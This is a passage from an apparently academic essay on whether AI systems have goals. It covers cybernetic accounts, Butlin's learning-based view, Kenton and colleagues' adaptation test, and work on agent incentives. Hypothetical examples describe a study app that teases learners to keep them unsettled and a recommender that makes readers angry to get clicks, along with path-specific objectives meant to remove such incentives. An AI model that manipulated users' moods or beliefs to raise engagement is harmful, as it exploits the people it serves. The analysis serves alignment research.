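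H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the same outcome always occurs and grows as the outcomes become more varied. They prove that the simplest regulator with the lowest possible entropy gives one fixed response to each event. In symbols, there is a function h from S to R.

The proof starts by supposing that a regulator with the lowest possible entropy of outcomes sometimes meets the same event with two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal, would lower the entropy. But the entropy was already as low as possible, so all the responses to a given event must lead to the same outcome. The regulator can therefore drop all but one of them without raising the entropy. The resulting function h, which assigns one response to each event, is what Conant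 and Ashby mean by a model.

This result is weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Being a "model" also requires very little here, since h may assign the same response to every event. And the theorem doesn't imply that every model is a good regulator. The study app's predictor could model the learner by producing accurate probabilities but regulate nothing, because another program picked the replies at random.

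Conant and Ashby's measure of success doesn't identify a goal either. Success on it means low entropy, and any constant outcome has low entropy. The entropy of whether the learner is settled is 0.88 bits after reassurance, 1.00 after an explanation and 0.72 after a tease. By this measure, the tease regulates the learner's state best, because it so reliably leaves learners unsettled. They also describe an older criterion, under which success means keeping outcomes within a set of good ones, but someone must still specify which outcomes are good.

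*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) builds on that older criterion and proves a version that covers every good regulator. An observer chooses a "good set" G of joint states of a device and its environment. The device is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R of joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. The theorem states that a device is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently with what it senses and always imply that its goal is met. The belief for each internal state is the set of environment states that occur with it in R.

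Suppose a thermostat switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 24. The room warms whenever the heating is on and cools whenever it is off, and its temperature changes by at most one degree between readings. Just after a reading, the room must then be between 19 and 24 degrees if the heating is on, and between 20 and 25 if it is off. An observer can treat these ranges as the thermostat's beliefs about the temperature, and both lie within a good set of 19 to 25 degrees.

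Virgo and colleagues point out that the same theorem attributes a belief to a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its belief can never change. They call such a model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The observer supplies the good set, as with the reward in Biehl and Virgo's definition. The theorem therefore assumes a goal and derives beliefs from it, so we can't use it to discover that a system with a predictor has a goal. It also covers only deterministic systems, which excludes an app whose learners respond probabilistically.

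### Too many goals, and goals out of reach

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 definition in 1950. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to almost everything in their paper, including their use of the word "correlation" and their statement that a system may reach a final condition.

Correlation alone is too broad a criterion for having a goal. A stone that rolls downhill and stops against a wall has reached a definite position relative to another object, but nobody thinks it was aiming for the wall. Requiring feedback excludes the stone but still admits some very simple devices. *The Things We Do* uses the flush toilet as its first example of feedback control. When the water level falls, a float opens a valve, and the rising water closes it again. A defender of the cybernetic account can accept that a toilet cistern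 has a goal in this sense. But then saying the same of the study app is a modest claim, and it gives no reason to think that the app cares about its learners or will plan around their objections.

The requirement of a final condition, by contrast, excludes too much. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat that waits at a mousehole when there is no mouse. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to be correlated with or to receive signals from. An app that keeps sending reminders to a learner who has deleted it raises the same problem. A thermostat in a house with a broken boiler is an easier case, because it can still compare the temperature with the set point inside it. But that answer depends on looking inside the device, which the 1943 paper had set out to avoid.

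Later accounts in the same tradition no longer require the system to reach its goal. They require a tendency to return towards a state after a disturbance, and they treat persistence despite obstacles and plasticity (using different means when circumstances change) as signs of a goal. On these accounts, the cat has a goal because it would pounce if a mouse appeared. The one-shot app shows some plasticity if it chooses different replies for different learners, but not persistence, because a failed reply doesn't affect anything it does later. The responsive app can show both.

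### A thermostat against a language model

People have recently begun again to cite feedback as a reason to deny that some very capable AI systems have goals. The psychologist Michael Tomasello studies how agency evolved in animals. In *Agency and Intentionality* (2025), he describes some organisms as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their behaviour is working. A companion article, *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), argues that AI research could benefit from studying these biological designs.

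Orange Pill Wiki's *Goal-Directed Agency*, an unsigned online summary of Tomasello's argument, attributes to him the view that a thermostat is a simple goal-directed agent and a large language model is not. The thermostat has a goal state, perceives the room, compares the two and acts to reduce the difference. The language model is stimulus-driven, because it responds to prompts but maintains no goal that it pursues through its own perception and action. On this view, greater intelligence would not remove the difference between them, which lies in how the parts are connected. According to the summary, Tomasello allows that a future system with perception and action in a real or virtual environment might qualify.

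*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets minimum conditions for being an agent and concludes that a thermostat fails them because it only compares the current temperature with its set point. The thermostat senses the effects of its own switching, but this only partly meets the paper's feedback condition, which requires more than a control loop.

The claim about language models is more plausible for a single reply than for a system that runs continuously. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of AI agent design, draws nearly the same boundary as Tomasello. It defines an agent by a closed loop of observing, deciding, acting and adjusting, which excludes single calls to a model but includes language models that run inside such loops. It treats the goal as something that governs a particular run, not as an internal component of the agent.

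Placing a language model inside a predict-and-select loop creates a larger system that might have a goal even if the model has none. The model still writes candidate replies in response to a prompt, and Tomasello's description of it can remain true, just as a thermometer taken out of a thermostat has no goal. The system's target, if there is one, is in the score, and the comparison happens in the selection step.

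Some researchers would reject this move from the model to the whole system. According to a summary of the paper, *Critique of the Agent Model*, by Eric Xing and collaborators, argues that genuine agency requires goals and decision-making to be internal to the system, and that external scaffolding is not enough. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts such arrangements with brains, where prediction is not functionally separate from muscle control and feedback processing. These are real differences from animals, but they are weak grounds for treating a thermostat as the better candidate for having goals, since it is also assembled from separable parts and its owner chooses its set point.

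The one-shot study app fails Tomasello's test because it never detects the result of its reply. The responsive app detects the result but still waits for the learner to write, whereas a thermostat acts unprompted. The app's operators could remove that difference by letting it contact learners who have gone quiet. If it scored replies by how likely the learner was to send another message, it would still have no goal state to compare with the learner's condition. The version that reassures the learner until they are probably settled does have a goal state, so by Tomasello's criterion it is at least as goal-directed as a thermostat, even if it runs on the same language model as an ordinary chatbot.

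## Goals as a product of design, selection and training

On the cybernetic account, a control loop's origin doesn't affect whether it has a goal. Other philosophers think its origin matters most. They hold that what a system is for depends on why it came to behave as it does. If they are right, two study apps could send identical replies even though only one has a goal.

### The makers' purposes

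In the most familiar version of this idea, an artefact's purpose belongs to the people who made it. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone designed it to do that. By the same reasoning, a company that wants attention has a goal, and its recommender is only a means to it. This view explains why we can call a machine faulty. A corkscrew that reliably shreds corks is a bad corkscrew because it doesn't do what it was designed to do.

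The makers' purpose can be a poor guide to what a machine does. Suppose a company wants learners to understand the material, assumes that interested learners write more, and scores its study app on how many messages they send. The app then teases unsettled learners because this gets them to write more. The company's purpose explains why the app exists but doesn't explain the teasing. A machine's purpose can also change while the machine stays the same. If a psychologist licenses the app to study how people cope with unanswered questions, the app serves a new purpose even though its replies are the same.

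According to the course slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini propose that a thing has no mental states of its own if someone else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette has none, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires explain every movement. The rule does not exclude a language model running in a loop with a memory, since no designer had beliefs about its particular outputs. Nor does it exclude the study app, if its operators did not know before training the predictor that a tease would score highest. But the rule also does not exclude a machine that picks replies by rolling dice, and nobody would credit that machine with a goal, so a theory of a machine's own goals also needs to explain where they come from.

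### Dretske's bird

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that they come from learning. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, presents his theory as an attempt to show how a physical thing could have meaning that it does not borrow from anyone else. For Dretske, an action is behaviour that thought controls. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, breaks this down into three conditions for an output to count as an action:

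1. An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

The standard example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at one and finds it tasty, and over time that visual state comes to trigger pecking. If the state had correlated with gravel instead, pecking would not have produced food and the bird would not have learned to peck. The state now causes pecking because of what it indicates, so Dretske was willing to say that the bird pecks because it "thinks" there are red pellets in front of it.

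A thermostat meets only the first condition. It has an internal state that correlates with a cold room and switches on the heating, but that connection came from its maker, not from learning. Dretske gave a similar example from nature, the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer because of how it evolved.

According to Butlin, Dennett (1991) objected in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* that it is unclear why learning should have this special role, when evolution or design can also connect the right state to the right behaviour. For example, a bird might hatch already disposed to peck at red pellets because its ancestors that did so ate better. Dretske's theory implies that the bird that learned to peck is acting and the hatchling is not, although both peck at the same pellets for similar reasons.

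One reply is that without a learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. Butlin calls this unsatisfying, and Dennett would not object to counting thermostats, since he was willing to apply the intentional stance to them. A better reply is that agents need some independence from what their designers knew, or more generally from the information that went into their initial form. Butlin thinks a full defence would need more, but grants Dretske the learning requirement to examine a different problem. His own theory therefore rests on a premise that someone who considers the hatchling an agent can reject.

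### Butlin's amendment

Butlin is concerned that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, it assigned a probability to every category, and the training algorithm then adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of activity inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation, training preserved the connection between the pattern and the output "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Having a function doesn't make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

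Butlin distinguishes supervised learning from reinforcement learning by what the feedback contains. In supervised learning, the feedback is only the correct answer, and the system's outputs don't affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes the next state, which depends partly on what the system just did, so the system does well by learning how to reach states from which it can get more reward. Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode of interaction.

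One of his examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games by a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves that estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a factor that discounts later rewards.

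Suppose a study app learns this way and can open a session with a joke or a diagnostic question. The joke earns a reward of 1 and ends the session. The question earns nothing, but lets the app follow up with a well-aimed explanation that earns 10 and ends the session. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap. The first time the app tries the question and then the explanation, its estimate for the explanation rises to 5 and its estimate for the question stays at zero. The next time, the gap for the question is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25, which is more than the joke can earn. The app will now open with the question because it leads to the reward for the explanation.

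Butlin therefore replaces Dretske's conditions with what he calls the instrumental view. On this view, an entity is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to inputs because of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. To be sensitive in this way, the process must be influenced by information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must function to promote a specific form of feedback over episodes of interaction.

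| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | Its labels do not affect the next image |
| Q-learning system | Yes | Credit for a reward passes back to earlier actions |
| R-Max, which learns a model of its environment | Yes | It searches several steps ahead for the most reward |
| Planner using a model from its programmer | No | It searches ahead but learns nothing |
| Bandit system | Generally no | It has no use for the effects of its choices on later inputs |
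| Supervised mimic of a reinforcement learner | No | It learns which choices to copy, not what they lead to |

The bandit case needs some care when the environment is a person. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) gives choosing between biased coins as an example of a problem without delayed consequences, and dialogue as one where they are central. Butlin excludes bandit systems because the state of their environment does not change, but a recommender's users do change. In the model by Lankireddy and colleagues, a bandit recommender shifts its users' tastes while treating those tastes as fixed. Butlin's view still gives the right result if the reason for excluding the recommender is that its learning cannot make use of the changes it causes in users.

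Butlin also separates goals from functions. A feature of a system acquires a function when learning or natural selection preserves it because of its effects. A leak in a gas hose may also persist because of its effects, if the fumes overcome the people trying to repair it, but the leak has no function. Training gives a user predictor the function of forecasting what users will do, so a wrong forecast is a real error. A goal belongs to a whole system and requires the more specific history described in the instrumental view. The predictor can therefore have a function even if the app that contains it has no goal.

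### Three apps that send the same replies

Butlin considers a hypothetical chatbot built on a language model trained on human dialogue. It might be good at predicting how a user would respond to a remark, and so how the remark would change the conversation. He does not think this alone would make it an agent. To take instrumental actions, it would also have to evaluate possible future states of the conversation, and combine its predictions and evaluations to choose what to say. A study app with a user predictor, a score and a selection step seems to have all these parts.

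Imagine three versions of the study app that always send the same replies, including the tease to an unsettled learner.

- The searching app has a predictor trained on logged conversations, a handwritten score that counts messages, and a selection step.
- The rewarded app learned by reinforcement learning in conversations with learners, with a reward for every further message.
- The copying app learned from the rewarded app's transcripts to send the same reply in the same situation.

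On Butlin's view, the rewarded app is an agent as long as its training credited replies for messages that came later in the conversation. The copying app is not an agent, because although its replies also tend to get messages, that tendency influenced its training only through the transcripts. Similarly, a student who copies a classmate's proof writes down steps that lead to the conclusion, but only the classmate chose them for that reason.

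The searching app is harder to classify. Like the planner, it searches with a model that engineers gave it, but that model was learned, as R-Max's was. The logs record what a learner wrote, what the app replied and what the learner did next, which is the kind of information that Butlin requires and that AlexNet's training pictures lacked. Supervised learning therefore doesn't disqualify the searching app, because engineers used it to train the forecast and the search chooses the reply, whereas in the copying app they used it to train the choice itself.

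This difference shows when each app is retrained after learners' habits reverse. If the new logs include all three replies, the searching app will switch from teasing to reassurance. The rewarded app will do the same after enough new conversations. The copying app will keep teasing if its engineers retrain it on the old transcripts, and will switch only once the rewarded app has produced new transcripts for it to copy.

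The searching app's short horizon is a more serious obstacle. Butlin counts R-Max as instrumental because it looks more than one step ahead, but an app that scores only the chance of the next message does not. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes the contextual bandit, in which a system sees some information before each choice but its action has no effect on the next state, so an action's value is just its expected reward. The one-reply app is a little different because the learner's next message is both its reward and its next input, so it does choose replies for their effect on an input. But it gives no weight to what that input makes possible, so on a strict reading of Butlin's definition it belongs with the bandit systems, as would the simplest version of the Chai chatbot system. A searching app that scored several exchanges ahead would qualify as an agent.

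If the searching app does have a goal, that is still partly because of its makers' purposes. Training gave the predictor the function of forecasting. When the engineers attached the score, they gave the combined system the function of getting messages. They also chose the rewarded app's reward. An app's goal depends on what the engineers built into the process, so if a company hopes for understanding but rewards messages, its app's goal will be to get messages.

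A training history can also help distinguish between goals that fit the app's choices equally well. The maximum-entropy measure cannot distinguish "another message" from "unsettled learner", because both fit the same replies. In the rewarded app's training, however, the tease earned credit because learners wrote back, and whether it unsettled them did not affect the credit. This supports "another message" as the goal, or more precisely, whatever the log counted as a message. If the log had recorded a double tap on the send button as two messages, training would have favoured replies that led to double taps.

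### The objection from identical behaviour

The rewarded app and the copying app may give the same reply to every possible input, so it is odd to say that only one has a goal.

Butlin accepts that whether something is an agent depends on its history as well as its current dispositions. Philosophers test such theories with the swampman, a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin thinks the swampman would not immediately be an agent, because an action is an output with a certain kind of cause, so whether an output is an action depends on why the system produces it.

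He also argues against basing agency on what happens inside a system at the moment it chooses. Neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it produces an output, so the two are hard to tell apart on that basis, even though they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This argument is effective against people who already agree that DQN is an agent and AlexNet is not, but someone who doubts that DQN is an agent can accept that the two are alike.

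*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that what makes something an agent is a present ability, the ability to model the outcomes of its possible actions. By that standard, the searching app is the clearest agent of the three, since it predicts the outcome of each reply before it sends one. The other two qualify only if training gave them such a model. Butlin (2023) gives some weight to how a system chooses, arguing in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model can do something that can reasonably be called acting for reasons.

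Theories of biological function face a similar objection. *Rethinking Biological Functions* notes that a new trait can help bacteria survive straight away, but if functions come from selection, the trait has no function until selection has acted on it over generations. Butlin's view is less exposed to this objection because a newly trained app already has the history it needs on its first day of use. But the study app's predictor is so small that an engineer could type in its probabilities by hand. On Butlin's view, the app would then be a planner with a supplied model and would lose its goal, even if every number stayed the same. This is hard to accept if goals are meant to help predict what the app does next, since that doesn't depend on where the numbers came from, but easier to accept if goals are meant to explain how the app came to behave as it does.

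The issue affects real systems, because developers often train one language model on the outputs of another. Meta's method in *CharacterFlywheel* is a mixed case. The chatbot learned by imitating sampled replies that were selected partly using predictors of user engagement. Because information about users' reactions influenced the training, the method is more like the rewarded app than the copying app, though the predictors covered users' immediate reactions rather than whole conversations.

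### Frozen systems and language models

Butlin considers two ways to treat a system that engineers freeze after training. On the first, an agent is anything that can learn to behave instrumentally, so an untrained system is already an agent and a frozen one no longer is. On the second, which Butlin prefers, an agent is something that performs actions. A system becomes one gradually, as learning comes to explain more of its outputs, and remains one after it stops learning. A frozen version of the rewarded app would therefore keep its goal after learners' habits reversed, and Butlin could say that its teasing now failed to achieve that goal. Because this view has no time limit, the app would still have the goal after years of failure.

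In 2022 Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. Each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next, but during training their outputs do not affect their inputs, so they cannot learn to exploit such effects. The course slides on language agents summarise his later paper, *The agency in language agents*, in which he is more willing to attribute agency to systems built on language models. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* reports that he treats basic chatbots as borderline, depending on how systematically they learn from the text in their input. He considers Reflexion, which evaluates its own attempts and uses the results in later ones, a clear case of an agent. Such a system can learn as a whole even when the language model inside it is frozen.

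According to the slides, chatbots fine-tuned by reinforcement learning on human preferences also count, with a qualification. Their training makes them sensitive to instrumental value from word to word within a reply, but it covers one prompt at a time instead of a conversation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of training as a single-step problem, in which the whole response is one action and ends the episode. This description makes the chatbot look like a bandit system, so whether it counts depends on what is treated as one output. On either description, the user's next message plays no part in the training, so if such a chatbot has a goal, it concerns how its finished reply will score.

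Developers have since extended reinforcement learning to many steps. *RAGEN* (2025) describes training in which a language model acts over several turns and receives new states and rewards from its environment. *SAPO* (2026) describes similar training, often with a single reward at the end of the episode. Systems trained this way fit Butlin's definition much better, but their goals usually concern finishing a task. Zhang and colleagues define ordinary text as an output that leaves the environment unchanged and count only commands and tool calls as changing it, which can't be right for a study app that affects its learners only through text. On Butlin's view, such training could give a language model a goal about its users if developers included real or simulated users in the environment and rewarded the model for what those users did, or for their state, over a whole conversation.

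## Goals as sensitivity to how users react

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The definition relies on this hypothetical rather than on the training history that explains how a system came to act as it does. By this definition, a study app has a goal only if a change in how learners react to its replies would lead it to send different ones.

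The idea behind the definition is that agents act for reasons. A firm sets the price it expects to be most profitable, so it would choose another price if it learned its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, and someone who looked only at that result could mistake it for an agent, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Kenton and colleagues raise this problem against the method of Orseau and colleagues, which compares how well goals and mechanisms predict what a system does. They add that the method struggles when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because a full description of its policy is then very short. The study app has only three replies, so the method struggles with it. An experimenter who can change how learners react may find out more from a single change.

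### A mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their method with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem like this one with arrows that show which variables directly affect others. Some variables are decisions, and others are utilities, the quantities a decision-maker tries to increase. Here one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

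Kenton and colleagues then give each variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the 0.75 chance of not slipping, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is the 0.9 chance that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

With these numbers, a mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability

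0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, left becomes the better choice. Left also becomes better if the cheese stays put but the mouse slips 75% of the time. If the experimenter makes both changes, right is better again. A mouse that learns of these changes will alter its decision rule, so the extended diagram has arrows to the decision rule from the mechanisms for position and cheese.

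The mouse must be able to find out about a change. It can learn from experience that the ice has changed because the change affects every round, whereas pushing the mouse to the left once affects only one.

The method also separates ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The mouse responds to where the cheese is even though nothing in the diagram depends on getting it. It stops responding only if its choice no longer affects anything. Kenton and colleagues take this pattern as the sign that cheese is the mouse's utility.

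A series of such experiments provably recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. The most demanding are that agents always choose the best policy, and that the experimenter can alter every mechanism and agents can learn about the changes. Making such changes is feasible in a simulation, but nobody can change the habits of a platform's users one at a time.

### Testing the study app

Suppose that the study app's learners change, so that reassurance starts to sound hollow and teasing becomes a welcome distraction. The chance of settling a learner falls from 0.7 to 0.3 for reassurance, rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for a tease and stays at 0.5 for an explanation. Settled learners still write again with probability 0.4 and unsettled learners with probability 0.9, so the chance of another message after reassurance is

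0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75.

It is 0.65 after an explanation and 0.50 after a tease.

The operators retrain two versions of the app on new data that cover all three replies. The version that scores messages switches from teasing to reassuring. The version that scores settledness switches from reassuring to teasing, provided that the operators can find out which learners are settled. Both adapt, so both pass the test. Frozen versions do worse because they keep their old replies. The frozen message app's chance of getting another message by teasing falls from 0.80 to 0.50, and the frozen settledness app's reassurance now settles only 30% of learners.

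This change shows that the retrained message app aims at something, but it doesn't show what that is. An app that scored how unsettled learners were would make the same switch, because reassurance now unsettles 70% of them. If the learners' writing habits were reversed, the two apps would send different messages after retraining, as this table shows.

| What changes | App that scores messages | App that scores settled learners | App that scores unsettled learners |
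|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tease | Reassure | Tease |
| How replies affect mood | Reassure | Tease | Reassure |
| How mood affects writing | Reassure | Reassure | Tease |
| Both | Tease | Tease | Reassure |

Making learners equally likely to write in any mood is the equivalent of handing out cheese at random. The message app then has no reason to react to changes in how its replies affect mood, but the other two apps still do. So the message app unsettles learners as a means of getting messages.

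### Thermostats and other fixed systems

Kenton and colleagues apply the same test to a thermostat. Suppose someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy does not adapt. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

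This is almost the reverse of the cybernetic account, on which the thermostat itself has a goal, regardless of its origin. It also differs from Butlin's view that a frozen app keeps the goal it acquired in training. Butlin generally excludes bandit systems, but Kenton and colleagues work through a bandit algorithm and identify its choice as a decision and its reward as a utility. The algorithm adapts when the rewards change, and they do not also require it to plan for later situations.

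A system can sometimes adapt even when its weights are frozen. Humans pass the test easily because someone can tell them that their actions now have different effects, and the same may be true of an app built on a language model. If its operators add a sentence to its instructions saying that reassurance now upsets learners, and the app changes its replies to suit its objective, it has adapted without any change to its weights. Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, since a person who never hears about a change won't adapt to it either.

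*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this definition and sets three conditions for what it calls functional agency. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt to results, as the paper's example of a robotic gripper does when it updates its grasping policy after successes and failures. The requirement to represent outcomes makes this version stricter. An app that repeated whichever replies had recently got an answer would adapt to its learners, but it might not represent the effects of its replies.

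### The dispute over predicted clicks

The adaptation test can identify what a system aims at. A related method is to start with a system that is already maximising something and work out what else it has a reason to influence. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online and wants students to do well in a test. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects test results. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because they can't. An earlier definition ignored whether control was possible, so it gave a chess program an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if the program had no way to do so.

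Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call the refined version an instrumental control incentive. A system has one over a variable X if, for every optimal policy π*, there is some alternative decision d for which

E_π*[ U_{X_d} | pa_D ] ≠ E_π*[ U | pa_D ].

U is the system's utility, and pa_D is the information it has when it decides. U_{X_d} is the utility it would get if X took the value it would have had after decision d, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. In the original study app, teasing is the best reply for getting messages, with a 0.80 chance of success. If the app teased but the learner's mood turned out as it would have after reassurance, the chance would be 0.55. Because these chances differ, the app has an instrumental control incentive over the learner's mood.

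Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. A path of arrows must lead from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. The diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

The paper applies this to a recommender whose designers want it to get clicks, but not by polarising users to make their clicks more predictable. The recommender chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's later opinions, and both affect clicks. Because posts affect clicks partly by changing the user's opinions, the recommender has an incentive to change those opinions.

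Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead. A separately trained model predicts these clicks from the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but those opinions no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to change them.

Kenton and colleagues redraw the new design with mechanism variables and reach a different conclusion. The recommender's policy depends on how the system predicts clicks. If engineers fitted the click model to past users' behaviour, those predictions depend in turn on how posts changed those users' opinions. The recommender's policy would then change if posts affected opinions differently, so Kenton and colleagues say that its influence on users can count as goal-directed.

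In an invented example, the recommender can show users with moderate opinions a run of calm posts or a run of angry ones. Readers who stay moderate click on 20% of the calm posts and 10% of the angry ones. However, the angry run turns half of its readers angry, and angry readers click on 50% of angry posts. The logs therefore show a click rate of

0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

for the angry run, and a model fitted to them predicts 30% for angry posts and 20% for calm ones. The recommender chooses the angry run, although its only information about users is that they started out moderate. If people stopped turning angry, the logged rate would fall to 10%, and the retrained recommender would choose the calm run. A model of what a reader with unchanged opinions would click predicts 10% for angry posts and 20% for calm ones, and leads to the calm run in both cases.

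The two verdicts therefore depend on different assumptions about whether the click model describes only users' initial tastes or also how the posts changed them. Everitt and colleagues say that the model must predict whether the original user would click, and they suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if shown individually. Kenton and colleagues, whose paper Tom Everitt also co-wrote, acknowledge that the proposal was probably meant to use such a model. Their remaining criticism is that the original diagram looks the same under both assumptions. They recommend trusting this kind of diagram only when no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

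The required model may be hard to build on a running platform, where almost everyone in the logs has already seen earlier recommendations. Freezing the click model after training doesn't solve this. In the invented example, a frozen model fitted to the logs would still predict 30% for the angry run, and the recommender would still choose that run partly because of its effect on readers.

However, a recommender can adapt to how posts change people without manipulating them. For example, it may drop a topic because people grow tired of it. The bandit recommender that Lankireddy and colleagues analysed treats tastes as fixed, but it might adapt in this way too. If users turned against whatever it showed them, its rewards would fall and it would try something else.

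### Influencing users without aiming to

A system can change its users in ways it doesn't aim to. Suppose that the study app's teases also keep learners up late, and that tired learners are no more likely to write than rested ones. The app would send exactly the same replies if the teases had no effect on sleep, so keeping learners up isn't one of its goals.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use this distinction to design systems that have no incentive to influence chosen parts of the world. They call a part of the world delicate if its desired state is hard to specify and it is easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs may be an example. Rewarding a recommender for giving people the right beliefs would require someone to decide what those are, so Farquhar and colleagues try to remove any incentive to change beliefs.

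An ordinary objective scores an action a by its total effect, including what it does to the delicate variable Z. A path-specific objective leaves out the part of the effect that runs through Z:

ordinary score: E[ U(a, Z_a) ]; path-specific score: E[ U(a, Z_ā) ].

Z_a is the value Z takes after action a, and Z_ā is the value it would have taken after a default action ā. In the example with angry posts, suppose the default is the calm run, which leaves opinions moderate. The recommender then scores the angry run at 10%, as if its readers had stayed moderate, and chooses the calm run.

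The method works only if the system has some other way of doing well. In the study app, replies affect messages only through the learner's mood. If an explanation were the default, all three replies would score 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, so the app would have no basis for choosing between them.

Farquhar and colleagues first demonstrate the method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1. A short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still there, so it takes the long one. If this agent sometimes acts at random and pushes the person in by accident, it will then use the short route. Its choice of route therefore depends on where the person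 is, but it never pushes the person in order to clear the way.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in a recommender simulation from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learned to pick articles that users would click on, and the program regularly replaced the least successful networks with copies of the most successful. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues changed the measure of success used for copying so that networks got no credit for clicks that came from changing users' preferences. They estimated what preferences would have been otherwise in three ways: keeping them at their starting values, simulating random recommendations, and assuming a simple rule for how preferences grow.

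Averaged over 100 runs, all three versions slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, with about the same accuracy as before. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these simulated users came to like anything they saw. An accurate recommender caused more, because it kept showing users the topics they already preferred. The simulation is small and its rule for changing preferences is an assumption, so it is weak evidence of how fast real tastes would move. But it does show that removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't always stop it from changing them.

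Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that the method makes a system safe only if unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, which they consider difficult to prove. They say it would fail if, for example, the most interesting posts for someone with a certain view were also the ones that radicalised them. A recommender that only looked for interesting posts would then push people in a consistent direction without aiming to. The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened to users otherwise, which experiments alone can't supply beyond a single step.

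### Where the system ends

Counting the creation process as part of the system makes the definition very permissive. If a plumber picked the rock to fit the pipe, the plumber and the rock together would adapt to a wider pipe. So if a frozen app and its creation process together have a goal, it may be only the company's goal. The case that the software itself has a goal is stronger when retraining is automatic. If learners change and the app refits its predictor overnight, its replies can change before anyone at the company notices, so no employee's decision about those learners explains the new replies.

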